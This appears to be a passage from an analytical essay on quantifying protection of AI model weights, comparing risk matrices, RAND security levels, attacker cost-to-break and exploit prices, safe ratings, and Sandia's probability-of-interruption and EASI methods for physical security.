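Cox's results concern the ratings themselves. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) instead reports two randomised experiments testing whether members of the British public understand the matrices. The experiments used matrices modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood category is five times as probable as the one below. The register used to label these categories 1 to 5, which hid the fivefold steps.

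In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw information about flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more in likelihood. People with the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people with the text averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the logarithmic matrix averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant improvement over the text after adjusting for numeracy.

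The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The second set of labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4 out of 18, an effect size f of 0.41 (0.1 is conventionally small and 0.4 large). Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people with the second set could read straight off the axis. Without those questions, the effect was still 0.34. The choice between a matrix and text had a much smaller effect, of 0.09.

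People scored higher with matrices than with text when Sutherland and colleagues included easier questions, such as which risk had the greater impact. The average score out of 24 was 14.0 with the standard matrix, 14.3 with the logarithmic one and 12.9 with text. Both matrices' advantages over text were statistically significant. The government used the logarithmic shape in its 2020 National Risk Register, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, where the researchers worked.

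When participants could lower a risk by one step in either likelihood or impact, they slightly preferred to lower its impact, whichever format they saw. Most participants were new to matrices, and security professionals might do better. But the results suggest an easy improvement to the labels OC1 to OC5, where raising the digit by one multiplies the budget by ten or a hundred. Printing budgets such as "$1 million" and "$10 million" next to the digits would probably help readers more than redesigning the table.

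### RAND's lowest band

Security levels have only one axis, so Cox's proofs about two-axis matrices don't apply to them directly. Range compression still affects them, particularly the feasibility scores that Nevo and colleagues used to build the benchmarks. The lowest score, 1, covers chances of up to 20%, so a 19% chance and a one-in-a-million chance get the same score, although the first is 190,000 times as likely.

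This matters because the benchmarks include a defence against an attack vector only at the security level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Eight of the 38 vectors, including placing an agent as a job candidate, armed break-in, and picking up signals that leak from hardware, score 1 for OC3 attackers but higher for OC4. RAND describes these eight as "likely infeasible" for attackers up to OC3. That description is reasonable for a one-in-a-million chance but odd for a 19% chance, and a score of 1 covers both.

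The difference grows when an attacker has several options or needs several steps. If the attempts are independent, the results are:

| Chance for each vector | At least one of eight works | Three chosen vectors all work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 8 in a million | 1 in a billion billion |

In the middle column, success means that the attacker completes one step towards theft, not that they have the weights, because the scores measure single steps. If the attacker needs three such steps in a row, the chance of success falls sharply, as the last column shows. Compression is an even bigger problem there, since a score of 1 for each of the three steps could mean a total chance of 1 in 125 or practically zero.

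The 83% figure assumes that every vector is at the top of its band, and there are other reasons to expect a lower one. Each score describes the member of the attacker category best suited to that attack, and the gang best at armed break-ins is unlikely to also be the best at placing job candidates. The scores also assume an average technology company with SL1 defences. Correlation between vectors, like correlation between repeated attempts, can raise or lower the figure, which drops to 20% if all eight vectors succeed or fail together. Still, RAND notes that distinct attack vectors can often act as independent paths to the weights, so a company at SL3 has good reason to ask whether its scores of 1 are closer to 20% or 1%.

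Narrower bands at the bottom of the scale would help. The National Risk Register divides likelihood at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so RAND's lowest band would cover three of the register's five categories and most of a fourth. Narrower bands would only be an improvement if experts can tell a 0.5% chance from a 3% chance, which is much harder than telling 30% from 70%.

RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights turned experts' yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then compared the scores for attackers' capability with those for the strength of defences to get "gap scores". These showed where a security level seemed too weak or too strong. If the comparison is a subtraction, it treats one point of attacker capability as equal to one point of defence. A gap of zero might then mean only that as many experts believed in the attack as in the defence, even if the attack would usually win. The problem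 is less serious than it would be if a formula set the levels automatically, because the researchers used the gaps to guide their revisions and then asked experts for more feedback.

### Matrices for sorting and discussion

Defenders of matrices reply that critics expect too much of them. Julian Talbot (2018) lists many of the same flaws but argues that a matrix can be very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and presenting them. In this view, much of the benefit comes from deciding where a risk belongs on the grid. To place "a researcher copies the weights", people from security, research and management have to say what they think would happen and how often, and may discover that they disagree. Talbot also criticises Cox's paper for defining consequences and likelihoods poorly, which a real team could improve. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly conclude that matrices should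 "inform, but not drive" decisions.

This reply answers some of the objections. If a team doesn't multiply ranks, it doesn't matter which end of the scale is 1. If it talks through its borderline cases, it will notice when a rating depends on an arbitrary choice between two categories. A matrix can also quickly separate the most serious threats from the least serious, which may be all a team needs from a first pass through 200 threats.

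Range compression remains, because it happens as soon as the team puts a threat in a cell. Wrong rankings also remain whenever the colours decide which threats get money or attention. Ratings still can't be added together. The international standard warns that no particular number of low risks makes a medium one, so eight routes to the weights can all be rated green even when the chance that at least one works is 83%. To catch this, the team has to go back to probabilities, at least for the routes it rated low.

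Testing can also justify trust in scores. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post otherwise critical of risk scores, says that simple scoring models can outperform intuition if someone checks their predictions against reality. Weather forecasters can do this readily, and Taggart and Wilke's *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives them a framework for issuing warnings from a matrix and evaluating the results consistently. An AI company can't check its rating for weight theft as easily, because it may wait years for a theft and might not detect one when it happens. Krisper, who wants to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, concedes that slow feedback is a problem for those methods too.

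## Cost to attack as a measure of strength

An AI company may wait years to learn whether its rating for weight theft was right, but it can try to estimate now what a theft would cost the attacker. This cost, which security engineers call the work factor, is the money, time or computation an attacker must spend to defeat a protection. The costs of an attack's steps can be meaningfully added together, unlike ordinal ratings.

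Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the work factor in 1975, in a list of principles for protecting information in computers. They borrowed it from physical security. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. The password may be good enough against someone who types one guess every five seconds, who would need 26 days to try them all. It is useless against a computer that tries a million a second and finishes in less than half a second.

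Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the principle would carry over to most computer protections. An attacker can guess a password by working through a list, but to get past many other protections, the attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for a mistake in the program. It is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

### Bits of security

The work factor is most useful in cryptography. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, and a key of n binary digits (bits) has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker with no better method tries the keys one by one and finds the right one, on average, halfway through. Cryptographers state strength in bits. A system has n bits of security if the best attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. Each added bit doubles the work, so ten added bits multiply it by 1,024.

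In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, measured the cost of this work for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government standard with a 56-bit key. It built a machine with about 1,500 custom chips that only tested keys. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the budget was about $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for materials. The final cost was under $250,000, though volunteers wrote the software. The machine won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, and EFF noted in its press release that a huge network of computers had set it.

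The machine was a little lucky, because it found the key after searching 24.8% of the possibilities. At its final speed of 92.6 billion keys a second, a full search would take nine days, so the average is four and a half. This is how long the same machine would need, on average, for longer keys:

| Key length | Average search time |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 4.5 days |
| 57 bits | 9 days |
| 64 bits | About 3 years |
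| 90 bits | About 200 million years |
| 128 bits | About 60 billion billion years |

For DES, one can draw the whole compromise curve, and it is a straight line. The machine has an 11% chance of finding a key within a day. EFF estimated that doubling the money roughly doubles the speed, so $260,000 of materials raises that chance to 22%, and about $1.2 million makes success certain.

Estimates of how hard encryption was to break had been badly wrong before EFF built its machine. At a congressional hearing in 1997, the director of the FBI asked how long a $3 million Cray computer would take to break one message. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years." The same $3 million spent on EFF's design would break a 64-bit key in under two months on average. Crowell had been asked about a general-purpose computer, but an attacker could buy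 cheaper hardware built for the task.

The DES calculation is simple because the attack is a search through a list of keys of known length. The attacker works in private on a copied message, so no defender can notice the attempts or change the key partway through. Each wrong key also leaves fewer to try. None of this holds for an attack on a company's network, where a failed attempt may alert the defender and no one knows how many flaws there are to find.

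Even in cryptography, the calculation assumes that no shortcut exists. Cryptographers usually can't prove this, so they infer it from years of failed attempts by experts to find one. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, found a further problem in the standard definition of security. The definition gives the highest probability of success among all possible attacks that cost at most a given amount, which makes it a compromise curve for ciphers. But it includes only the cost of running an attack, not the cost of finding it.

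The omission matters because some attacks depend on information that somebody has to work out beforehand. A burglar with a safe's combination written on a card needs only ten seconds to open it, but the fact that such a card could exist doesn't make the safe weak. Bernstein and Lange gave strong evidence that such attacks exist against several widely used systems and would take far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps usually claimed necessary to break them. But finding and using these attacks would take much more work than using ordinary ones. They therefore told users not to worry and said the problem was the definition, which makes the systems look weaker than they are.

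No fixed discount corrects the error, because the exponent falls by a factor of 1.5 for elliptic-curve systems but only 1.16 for RSA. Bernstein and Lange recommended counting the chip area an attack needs as well as its running time, and changing the definition to account for whether anyone could feasibly construct the attack. The distinction between constructing an attack and running it matters even more for ordinary software, where finding a flaw can be most of the cost and using it costs very little.

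### Schechter's cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defined a system's cost to break as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted that anyone could calculate how long it takes to find a flaw. Schechter proposed that a company could instead offer money for a flaw and see whether anyone sells one.

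Market prices can put upper and lower bounds on the cost to break a piece of software. If a researcher accepts $5,000 for a working exploit, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. The software's maker can find a lower bound by offering a reward for every new flaw and fixing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, which suggests that the cost to break is at least the reward.

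To avoid overpaying, the maker can start with a low reward and raise it until someone claims it. A tester who has found a flaw could wait for a higher reward, but another tester might report the flaw first. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives an example in which the reward starts at $250 and reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a claim, and the maker advertises the $1,018 reward as evidence of security.

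Ozment also pointed out that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, since it must also cover the tester's risk and transaction costs. Some people won't sell to the maker because the black market pays more or they want to use the flaw themselves. The lower bound also depends on enough capable people knowing about the offer and having access to the product.

That last assumption is a serious obstacle for an AI company. Testers can buy a copy of a program and attack it at home, but they can't buy a copy of the company's network, staff and buildings. The method would also be expensive. The company could only show that its weights cost at least $10 million to steal (the maximum budget of an OC4 operation) by offering $10 million and paying it again for every new route someone found.

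### Exploit prices in 2025 and 2026

Software makers now run reward schemes, known as bug bounties, on a large scale. Apple (2025) announced that it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, or an average of about $44,000 each. It also raised its top rewards:

| Attack on an Apple device | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million |
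| Remote, with one click by the user | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless, from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From inside a restricted app | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Bonuses can bring the largest award to more than $5 million. The table doesn't rank attacks purely by difficulty, because Apple also considers which attacks it sees in the real world and is cutting rewards for routes that real attackers seldom use. A difficult route may therefore earn little. In the announcement, Apple also offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service, and notes that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack. By Schechter's reasoning, that supports a lower bound equal to whatever Apple offered before the increase, but does not yet support one of $1 million.

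Brokers buy exploits to resell them, often to governments, and they advertise higher prices. ForkLog reports offers of up to $7 million for an iPhone attack that needs no click and leaves no trace, and up to $5 million for one on Android. Operation Zero, another broker, once offered $20 million. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive thought rivals were also paying more than their published prices but hadn't updated their lists.

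An advertised price doesn't show that anyone sold an exploit for that amount. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades prices by the evidence behind them and treats the $20 million as an offer only. One of the better-supported figures is $900,000 for the security firm Azimuth in the San Bernardino case, in which the FBI wanted to get into a dead attacker's iPhone. If nobody accepts a broker's $20 million offer, the exploit may cost more than that to make, or sellers may not trust the broker.

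A thief after model weights also may not need a phone exploit, though phone exploits get most of the attention. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) surveyed public price lists and found that exploits for edge devices, the equipment where a company's network meets the internet, sell for much less than other exploits. The asking price in one forum listing in *Confirmed Historical Prices* was $30,000 for an exploit against FortiOS, the software on a common brand of firewall.

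Comparisons of attack prices can easily mix up different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes between a defect, a basic exploit built on it, a chain of exploits and actual access to a target, each of which has its own price. Ellis argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price, because its value depends on what a particular buyer can do with it and how long it will last. Price is therefore partly a measure of demand. If spies lost interest in iPhones, iPhone exploits would get cheaper even though the phones were no easier to break into.

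It has become harder to predict how long an exploit will last. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written for a security firm, uses "half-day" for a flaw that the software's vendor still doesn't know about, but that someone else will probably find soon because AI models are searching the software so intensively. Such a flaw still has value, but the buyer may discover that a rival already has it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that in one test, by a company that sells AI security testing, the AI cost of finding a critical browser flaw fell from $43 in July 2026 to about $4 in September. Finding a flaw is cheaper than building a reliable attack on it, but a price from 2024 is a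 poor guide to the current cost of either.

### The cheapest path

An exploit price covers one way in. The cost of breaking a whole system is the cost of the cheapest path to the attacker's goal:

cost of the system = the minimum, over all paths, of the path's expected cost.

The expected cost of a successful attack includes the failed attempts before it. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and spends c/p. An attack that costs $10,000 per attempt and works one time in a hundred has an expected cost of $1 million.

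Consider a company that encrypts its weights with a 128-bit key. RAND includes bribery among its attack vectors but gives no price for it, and all the figures in this table are hypothetical:

| Path | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the key | Beyond any budget | – | Beyond any budget |
| Use a chain of new exploits | $1.5 million | 50% | $3 million |
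| Bribe an engineer who can use the key | $400,000 | 20% | $2 million |
| Send staff deceptive emails | $20,000 | 0.5% | $4 million |

Bribery is the cheapest way to break this system, at an expected cost of $2 million. Moving to a 256-bit key would square the number of possible keys but leave the cost of breaking the system at $2 million, because the attacker would still use bribery. Halving a bribe's chance of success would raise the expected cost of bribery to $4 million, but the cost of breaking the system would rise only to $3 million, because exploits would then be the cheapest attack. A company that knew only the strength of its encryption could not tell which defenses to spend money on.

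The minimum is also easy to overestimate, because it covers only the paths that somebody thought of. Adding a forgotten path can lower it but never raise it. RAND expects that some attack vectors are unknown to security experts. As an example of how accessible some known ones are, it mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

An attacker with less than $2 million can still succeed against a system whose expected cost to attack is $2 million. Someone with $400,000 can try one bribe, with a 20% chance of success. Someone with $2 million can try five, with a 67% chance that at least one succeeds if the attempts are independent, though an engineer who refuses may well report the offer. An attacker with $20,000 can still send the emails. The expected cost reduces the compromise curve to a single number, much as a level does, so two systems with the same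 expected cost can differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker with little money.

The thief may have alternatives to attacking the company. *Cybersecurity Strategies* describes QuERIES, a method for judging how well software is protected, which also considers what it would cost the adversary to develop the same thing or obtain it by other means. A state that could train an equivalent model for $80 million has little reason to spend $200 million stealing one, but a criminal group without chips or researchers doesn't have that option.

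### Marginal cost and reuse

RAND's main objection to cost estimates is that they are usually total costs. A state that already owns an exploit faces only the marginal cost, the cost of one more attack, which is much lower. Even if it costs $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that takes over a computer through the Chrome browser, an analyst can't conclude that a company is safe from anyone who can't spend that much, because states reuse such tools.

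The DES machine shows how large the difference can be. The first key cost EFF about $210,000. If the machine ran for three years at 4.5 days a key, it would find about 240 keys, at an average cost of less than $900 each, plus electricity.

Schechter had noticed the problem in a footnote. A system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if the thief can't spread the $1,000 over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, then worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another until someone discovers and fixes the flaw:

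E = [(1 − P_f) × ℓ − P_c × F] / P_d

Here ℓ is the loot from each theft, P_f is the chance that an attack fails, P_c is the chance of conviction, F is the punishment in dollars, and P_d is the chance that a single use reveals the flaw and leads to a patch. The numerator is the average profit from one theft. An exploit can be used 1/P_d times on average before it stops working, so dividing by P_d gives the average total profit from the exploit.

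With loot of $100,000, a 20% chance of failure, a 1% chance of a $1 million punishment and a 5% chance of discovery, each theft earns $70,000 on average, and an exploit that can be reused until it is discovered is worth $1.4 million. A company with $100,000 to steal is therefore still in danger if the exploit costs $500,000, because the thief can use it on other victims too. Doubling the chance of discovery to 10% halves the exploit's value to $700,000, even if defenders never stop an attack they haven't seen before.

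The model applies best to products that many organisations use, such as browsers and firewalls. A flaw in a system that one AI company built for itself can be used only against that company, so the attacker can't spread the cost across many victims. Schechter and Smith make a related argument for custom detection tools, which thieves can't buy and practise against. They also assume that thieves want money and avoid attacks they expect to lose money on. A state may value the weights much more highly and have little fear of conviction.

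Reusing an exploit has an expected cost, even for a state, because each use may expose it. If the exploit would cost $500,000 to replace and each use carries a 5% risk of exposure, the expected cost is $25,000 per use. Analysts can include this in the marginal cost of an attack, though they have to guess the risk.

### Naming the attacker and the starting assets

Marginal cost is one case of a wider objection, that the cost of an attack depends on who is attacking. Read literally, Schechter's lowest cost "for anyone" includes a researcher who has permission to copy the weights and needs only a disk to put them on. Cost also depends on what the attacker knows. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. Someone who has heard a rumour of a flaw can therefore find it at lower cost than someone who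 hasn't.

The best reply is to give the cost for a named attacker with stated starting assets. Suppose a state attacking the hypothetical system above already owns the $1.5 million exploit chain. Each attempt takes $50,000 of staff time and has a 10% risk of exposing the chain, which adds an expected loss of $150,000. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the expected cost of a successful attack is $400,000.

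| Attacker | Starting assets | Cheapest path | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | No access, no exploits | Bribery | $2 million |
| State operation | A working exploit chain | Exploits | $400,000 |
| Researcher | Permission to copy the weights | Copying | The price of a disk |

The state has to spend only a fifth as much as the criminals, although it is far more capable. Counting only this additional spending resolves RAND's objection and is consistent with RAND's own budgets, which also exclude what the attacker already has. An OC4 budget of $10 million is therefore not comparable with a total cost, which includes those existing resources. Total cost is still useful for judging how many new attackers could build the capability from nothing.

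A harder objection is that money doesn't buy skill or access at a fixed rate. EFF could double its machine's speed by doubling its spending, but a gang that doubles its budget can't count on finding a corrupt engineer twice as fast. Even exploits are awkward to buy because, as d'Antoine explains, customers generally don't specify exactly what they want and can't inspect an exploit before paying for it. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which reports work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone doesn't control the market in flaws, and that defenders can shrink attackers' stockpiles more efficiently by paying for better tools to find flaws.

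Stating the attacker's team, time and equipment alongside the budget partly addresses this, and Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, already rates attacks partly on such factors. But some assets have no meaningful price, because a criminal group can't buy a state's legal power to intercept communications or the access an intelligence service has built up over decades. A cost estimate should list these assets as conditions ("for an attacker who can already read the company's internet traffic") instead of adding an invented sum to the total.

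The remaining objection is that cost leaves out deterrence. An attack that risks prison or a diplomatic crisis is less attractive than an equally expensive one that risks nothing. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2007) treats the expected cost of finding a flaw as a measure of strength, and strength as only one factor in risk, alongside others such as the number of potential adversaries, their incentive to attack and the risk they would face. On this view, cost to attack is a valid measure of strength, but a company that wants to know how likely a theft is must estimate the other factors separately.

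## Delay times and probability of interruption in physical security

Safe makers measure a safe's strength by its delay time, the number of minutes it resists a specified attacker with specified tools. Engineers who protect nuclear material calculate the probability that a site stops an attack from delay times, the chance of detecting an intruder, and the time guards take to arrive.

### Safe ratings in minutes

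UL, an American product-testing company, rates safes under the UL 687 standard. A safe labeled TL-15 must resist attack with tools ("TL" stands for tool) for 15 minutes of net working time. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, this counts only the time a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary, with pauses and changes of tools, takes far longer.

*Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*, a locksmith's guide, lists the tools allowed in the TL-15 test: common hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools, grinding points, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. In the TL-30 test, described in American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers get 30 minutes and may also use abrasive cutting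 wheels and power saws. The same group of engineers usually does the testing, according to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*. This makes the ratings easier to compare but ties them to one group's skill.

UL (2009) lists classes of safe that cover attacks the basic labels leave out. "TR" adds cutting torches, "TX" adds explosives, and "X6" adds attacks on the body of the safe. Testers attack an ordinary TL-30 safe only from the front, so its 30-minute rating doesn't apply to a burglar who cuts through the back.

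A TL-30 label means that testers failed to get into a sample of that model within 30 minutes. The label contains no probability, and it would be the same whether the testers needed one more minute or another five hours.

### Resistance units in EN 1143-1

The European standard for safes and strongrooms, EN 1143-1, gives credit for the tools an attack needs as well as the time it takes. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition. The testers study the manufacturer's drawings, choose the attack they expect to give the lowest score, and time it. The laboratory then calculates the safe's resistance value, in resistance units (RU):

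resistance value = minutes of tool use × highest tool coefficient + sum of the tools' basic values.

The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might give the burglar away, and runs from 5 RU per minute for light tools to 35 for the heaviest. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, carry and use. One minute with a tool of coefficient 1 and basic value 0 would equal 1 RU.

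Suppose testers get into a safe after 12 minutes with an electric hammer. The coefficient is 10, and the basic values of the hammer and its chisels add up to 30, so the safe scores 12 × 10 + 30 = 150 RU. Another safe takes 30 minutes to get into with light hand tools, which have a coefficient of 5 and basic values of 0, so it also scores 30 × 5 + 0 = 150 RU.

The score determines the grade. These are the minimum values for some of the eleven grades of ordinary safe:

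| Grade | Partial access (a hole about 12 cm across) | Complete access (a hole about 35 cm across, or an open door) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 RU | 50 RU |
| III | 80 RU | 120 RU |
| IV | 120 RU | 180 RU |
| V | 180 RU | 270 RU |
| X | 900 RU | 1,350 RU |

If the 150 RU were for complete access, both safes could reach grade III but not grade IV. But the difference between them would matter to a company whose guards take 20 minutes to arrive. One safe might last only 12 minutes of tool use, although the noise of the hammer makes it more likely that someone calls the guards. The grade combines delay and detectability in one number, and the buyer can't separate them without the test report.

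The test rules also limit what a grade covers. No more than two people may work on the safe at once, and they may not pick or manipulate the lock, which has its own standard. According to the standard for safes, real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the tests, and the results depend on the testing team's skill. The grade is therefore a cautious estimate of delay, though the team's skill could make it too high or too low.

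### US government containers

The US government sets separate times for different kinds of entry. Forced entry leaves obvious damage. Covert entry leaves traces that an inspector would find but an ordinary user would not, and surreptitious entry leaves no trace that even an inspector would find. DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* gives these times for containers now in production:

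| Class | Typical contents | Forced | Covert | Surreptitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weapons, money, classified material | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| 5-W | Weapons only | 10 minutes | No requirement | No requirement |
| 6 | Classified documents | No requirement | 30 minutes | 20 hours |

A Class 6 cabinet must provide 20 hours of protection against a spy who wants to copy its contents and leave unnoticed, but it has no required delay time against a crowbar. A single delay time for both attacks would mislead someone who stores secrets. Model weights are like secret documents because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

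A rating based on a sample also assumes that later products are as good as the sample. In 2017 the government removed the manufacturer Fedsafes from its list of approved suppliers after retests of the company's Class 5 cabinets repeatedly gave inconsistent results. The cabinets already in use kept their approval.

Delay is of little use if nobody will respond to the break-in. A burglar who breaks into an empty building on Friday night then has until Monday morning to open a safe rated to resist attack for 30 minutes.

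### The nuclear method

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, developed a method that includes the guards. Mary Lynn Garcia explains it in a standard textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) summarises Garcia's view that deterrence has little value for protecting an asset, and that a system should instead make detection likely enough, and delay long enough, for a response.

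Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), from a training course, describes the calculation. In outline:

1. Divide the site into areas, one inside another, and list the doors, fences, walls and windows between them. Each route through them to the target is an adversary path.
2. For each barrier on a path, estimate the probability of detecting the intruder and the delay.
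3. Find the response time, from the first sensor signal until enough guards are in position to confront the intruder.
4. Work backwards from the end of the path to the critical detection point, the last place where detection still leaves the guards enough time.
5. Calculate the probability of interruption, which is the chance of detecting the intruder at or before that point.
6. Estimate the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that the guards capture, kill or drive off the intruder once they have interrupted the attack.
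7. Multiply the two probabilities to get the system's effectiveness on that path, and take the lowest result over all paths as the effectiveness of the whole site.

Here is an invented example with three layers of protection and guards who take 300 seconds to respond:

| Layer | Chance of detection | Delay left after detection | Enough for a 300-second response? | Enough for 360 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
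| Fence | 0.5 | 400 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Building door | 0.7 | 320 seconds | Yes | No |
| Vault | 0.9 | 120 seconds | No | No |

The critical detection point is the building door. The intruder gets past the fence and the door undetected with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of interruption is 0.85. If the guards win 80% of the confrontations, the system's effectiveness is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

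If the guards are 60 seconds slower, only an alarm at the fence is early enough, and one at the door is too late. The probability of interruption falls to 0.50 and effectiveness to 0.40.

The vault has the best sensor on the site, but it adds nothing to the probability of interruption in either case, and neither would a perfect one. With the slower guards, adding 60 seconds of delay at the vault would restore the probability to 0.85, because an alarm at the door would then leave them 380 seconds. Adding the same 60 seconds outside the fence would not help, because nobody would know about the intruder yet.

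### Uncertain times and the EASI model

The sudden drop from 0.85 to 0.50 comes from treating delay and response times as exact, when in reality both vary. Sandia's EASI model (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) accounts for this by giving each time an average and a standard deviation. Bennett and Sasser (1978) programmed it for pocket calculators in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*.

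For each sensor, EASI multiplies the probability that this sensor is the first to raise the alarm by the probability that the guards then arrive in time. It adds these products to get the probability of interruption. To find the second probability, EASI subtracts the average response time from the average remaining delay and divides the difference by its standard deviation. It then uses a bell curve to convert the result, z, into a probability, which the calculator program approximates as 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7z)).

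Suppose each time in the example has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, which is about what Sandia uses in its own exercises. With a 300-second response, EASI gives:

| Layer | Chance that it raises the first alarm | Chance that guards then arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Building door | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Vault | 0.135 | 0.04 |

The probability of interruption is now 0.61 instead of 0.85, mainly because an alarm at the door leaves the guards only 20 seconds to spare. Slowing the guards by 60 seconds reduces it to 0.45. The drop is smaller than before, but both probabilities are lower than those from fixed times.

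The same thing happens in an exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), where a saboteur tries to blow up plutonium in a reactor building. Guards respond in 146 seconds on average, and 164 seconds of delay remain at the critical detection point. EASI gives a probability of interruption of 0.54, while fixed times would give about 0.78. Analysts can avoid this error by entering a response time that the guards almost always meet. Sandia's 2007 course did this, using fixed delays and a "reliable" response time from the site's plans.

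EASI is also useful for comparing improvements. In Bennett and Sasser's main example, a saboteur crosses a fence and an open area watched by cameras, then breaks through two locked doors. The door sensors work 97% of the time, but when the first one goes off, the saboteur needs only 3.6 more minutes on average, and the guards need four.

| Version of the site | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
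| As first described | 0.35 |
| Cameras detect 80% of intruders instead of 30% | 0.75 |
| Guards arrive in two minutes instead of four | 0.91 |

A manager could compare the cost of better cameras with the cost of moving the guards closer, which a grade for the whole site would not allow. The ranking of the options is probably more reliable than the probabilities themselves, since an error in the estimate of the saboteur's drilling speed affects all three rows.

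These results are for one path. Snell and Bingham (1989), in *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm*, note that a moderately complex site can have millions of paths, particularly if the guards aim to catch a thief on the way out, because every way in combines with every way out. In one test case, an older program took more than a day to check 6.7 million combinations of path and tactic. Their algorithm took about four minutes because it searched for the most vulnerable paths first. However, a faster search still can't find a path that the analyst left off the diagram.

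### Neutralisation and the problem with multiplying

The probability of neutralisation is harder to calculate than the probability of interruption, because it depends on the outcome of a fight. Sandia lists expert opinion, simple calculations, computer simulations and mock attacks as ways to estimate it, with a trade-off between accuracy and cost.

Slides from Sandia's 2007 course also call the shortcut in the example above a "now-discredited" method. It multiplies the probability of interruption from a path model by a neutralisation figure from a crude model of the fight, and treats the result as effectiveness. The course used it only because there was no time to teach the alternative, in which analysts turn a weak path into a detailed attack plan and simulate the whole attack.

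The product is correct if both probabilities describe the same attack, but the second depends on how the guards came to interrupt the intruder. Guards who learn of an intruder at the fence have 100 seconds to spare and may arrive in greater numbers than guards who learn at the door and have 20. Using 0.8 for both cases ignores this difference and probably makes the slower response look better than it is, since late guards may do worse in the fight as well as miss more intruders.

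### The design basis threat

A probability of stopping an intruder means little unless the analyst specifies the kind of intruder. Nuclear sites use a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, tools and inside help. Designers who follow Sandia's manual for nuclear power plants analyse a protection system's effectiveness against this threat.

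The design basis threat plays the same role as RAND's operational capacity categories, but a nuclear analyst then calculates a probability, where RAND writes "likely". An effectiveness of 0.68 means that one attempt by the specified attackers has a 32% chance of success. This is one point on the site's compromise curve, and the curve may be steep nearby. If better tools saved the attackers 25 seconds at the vault, an alarm at the door would leave 295 seconds instead of 320, and the probability of interruption would again fall to 0.50 if the times are treated as fixed.

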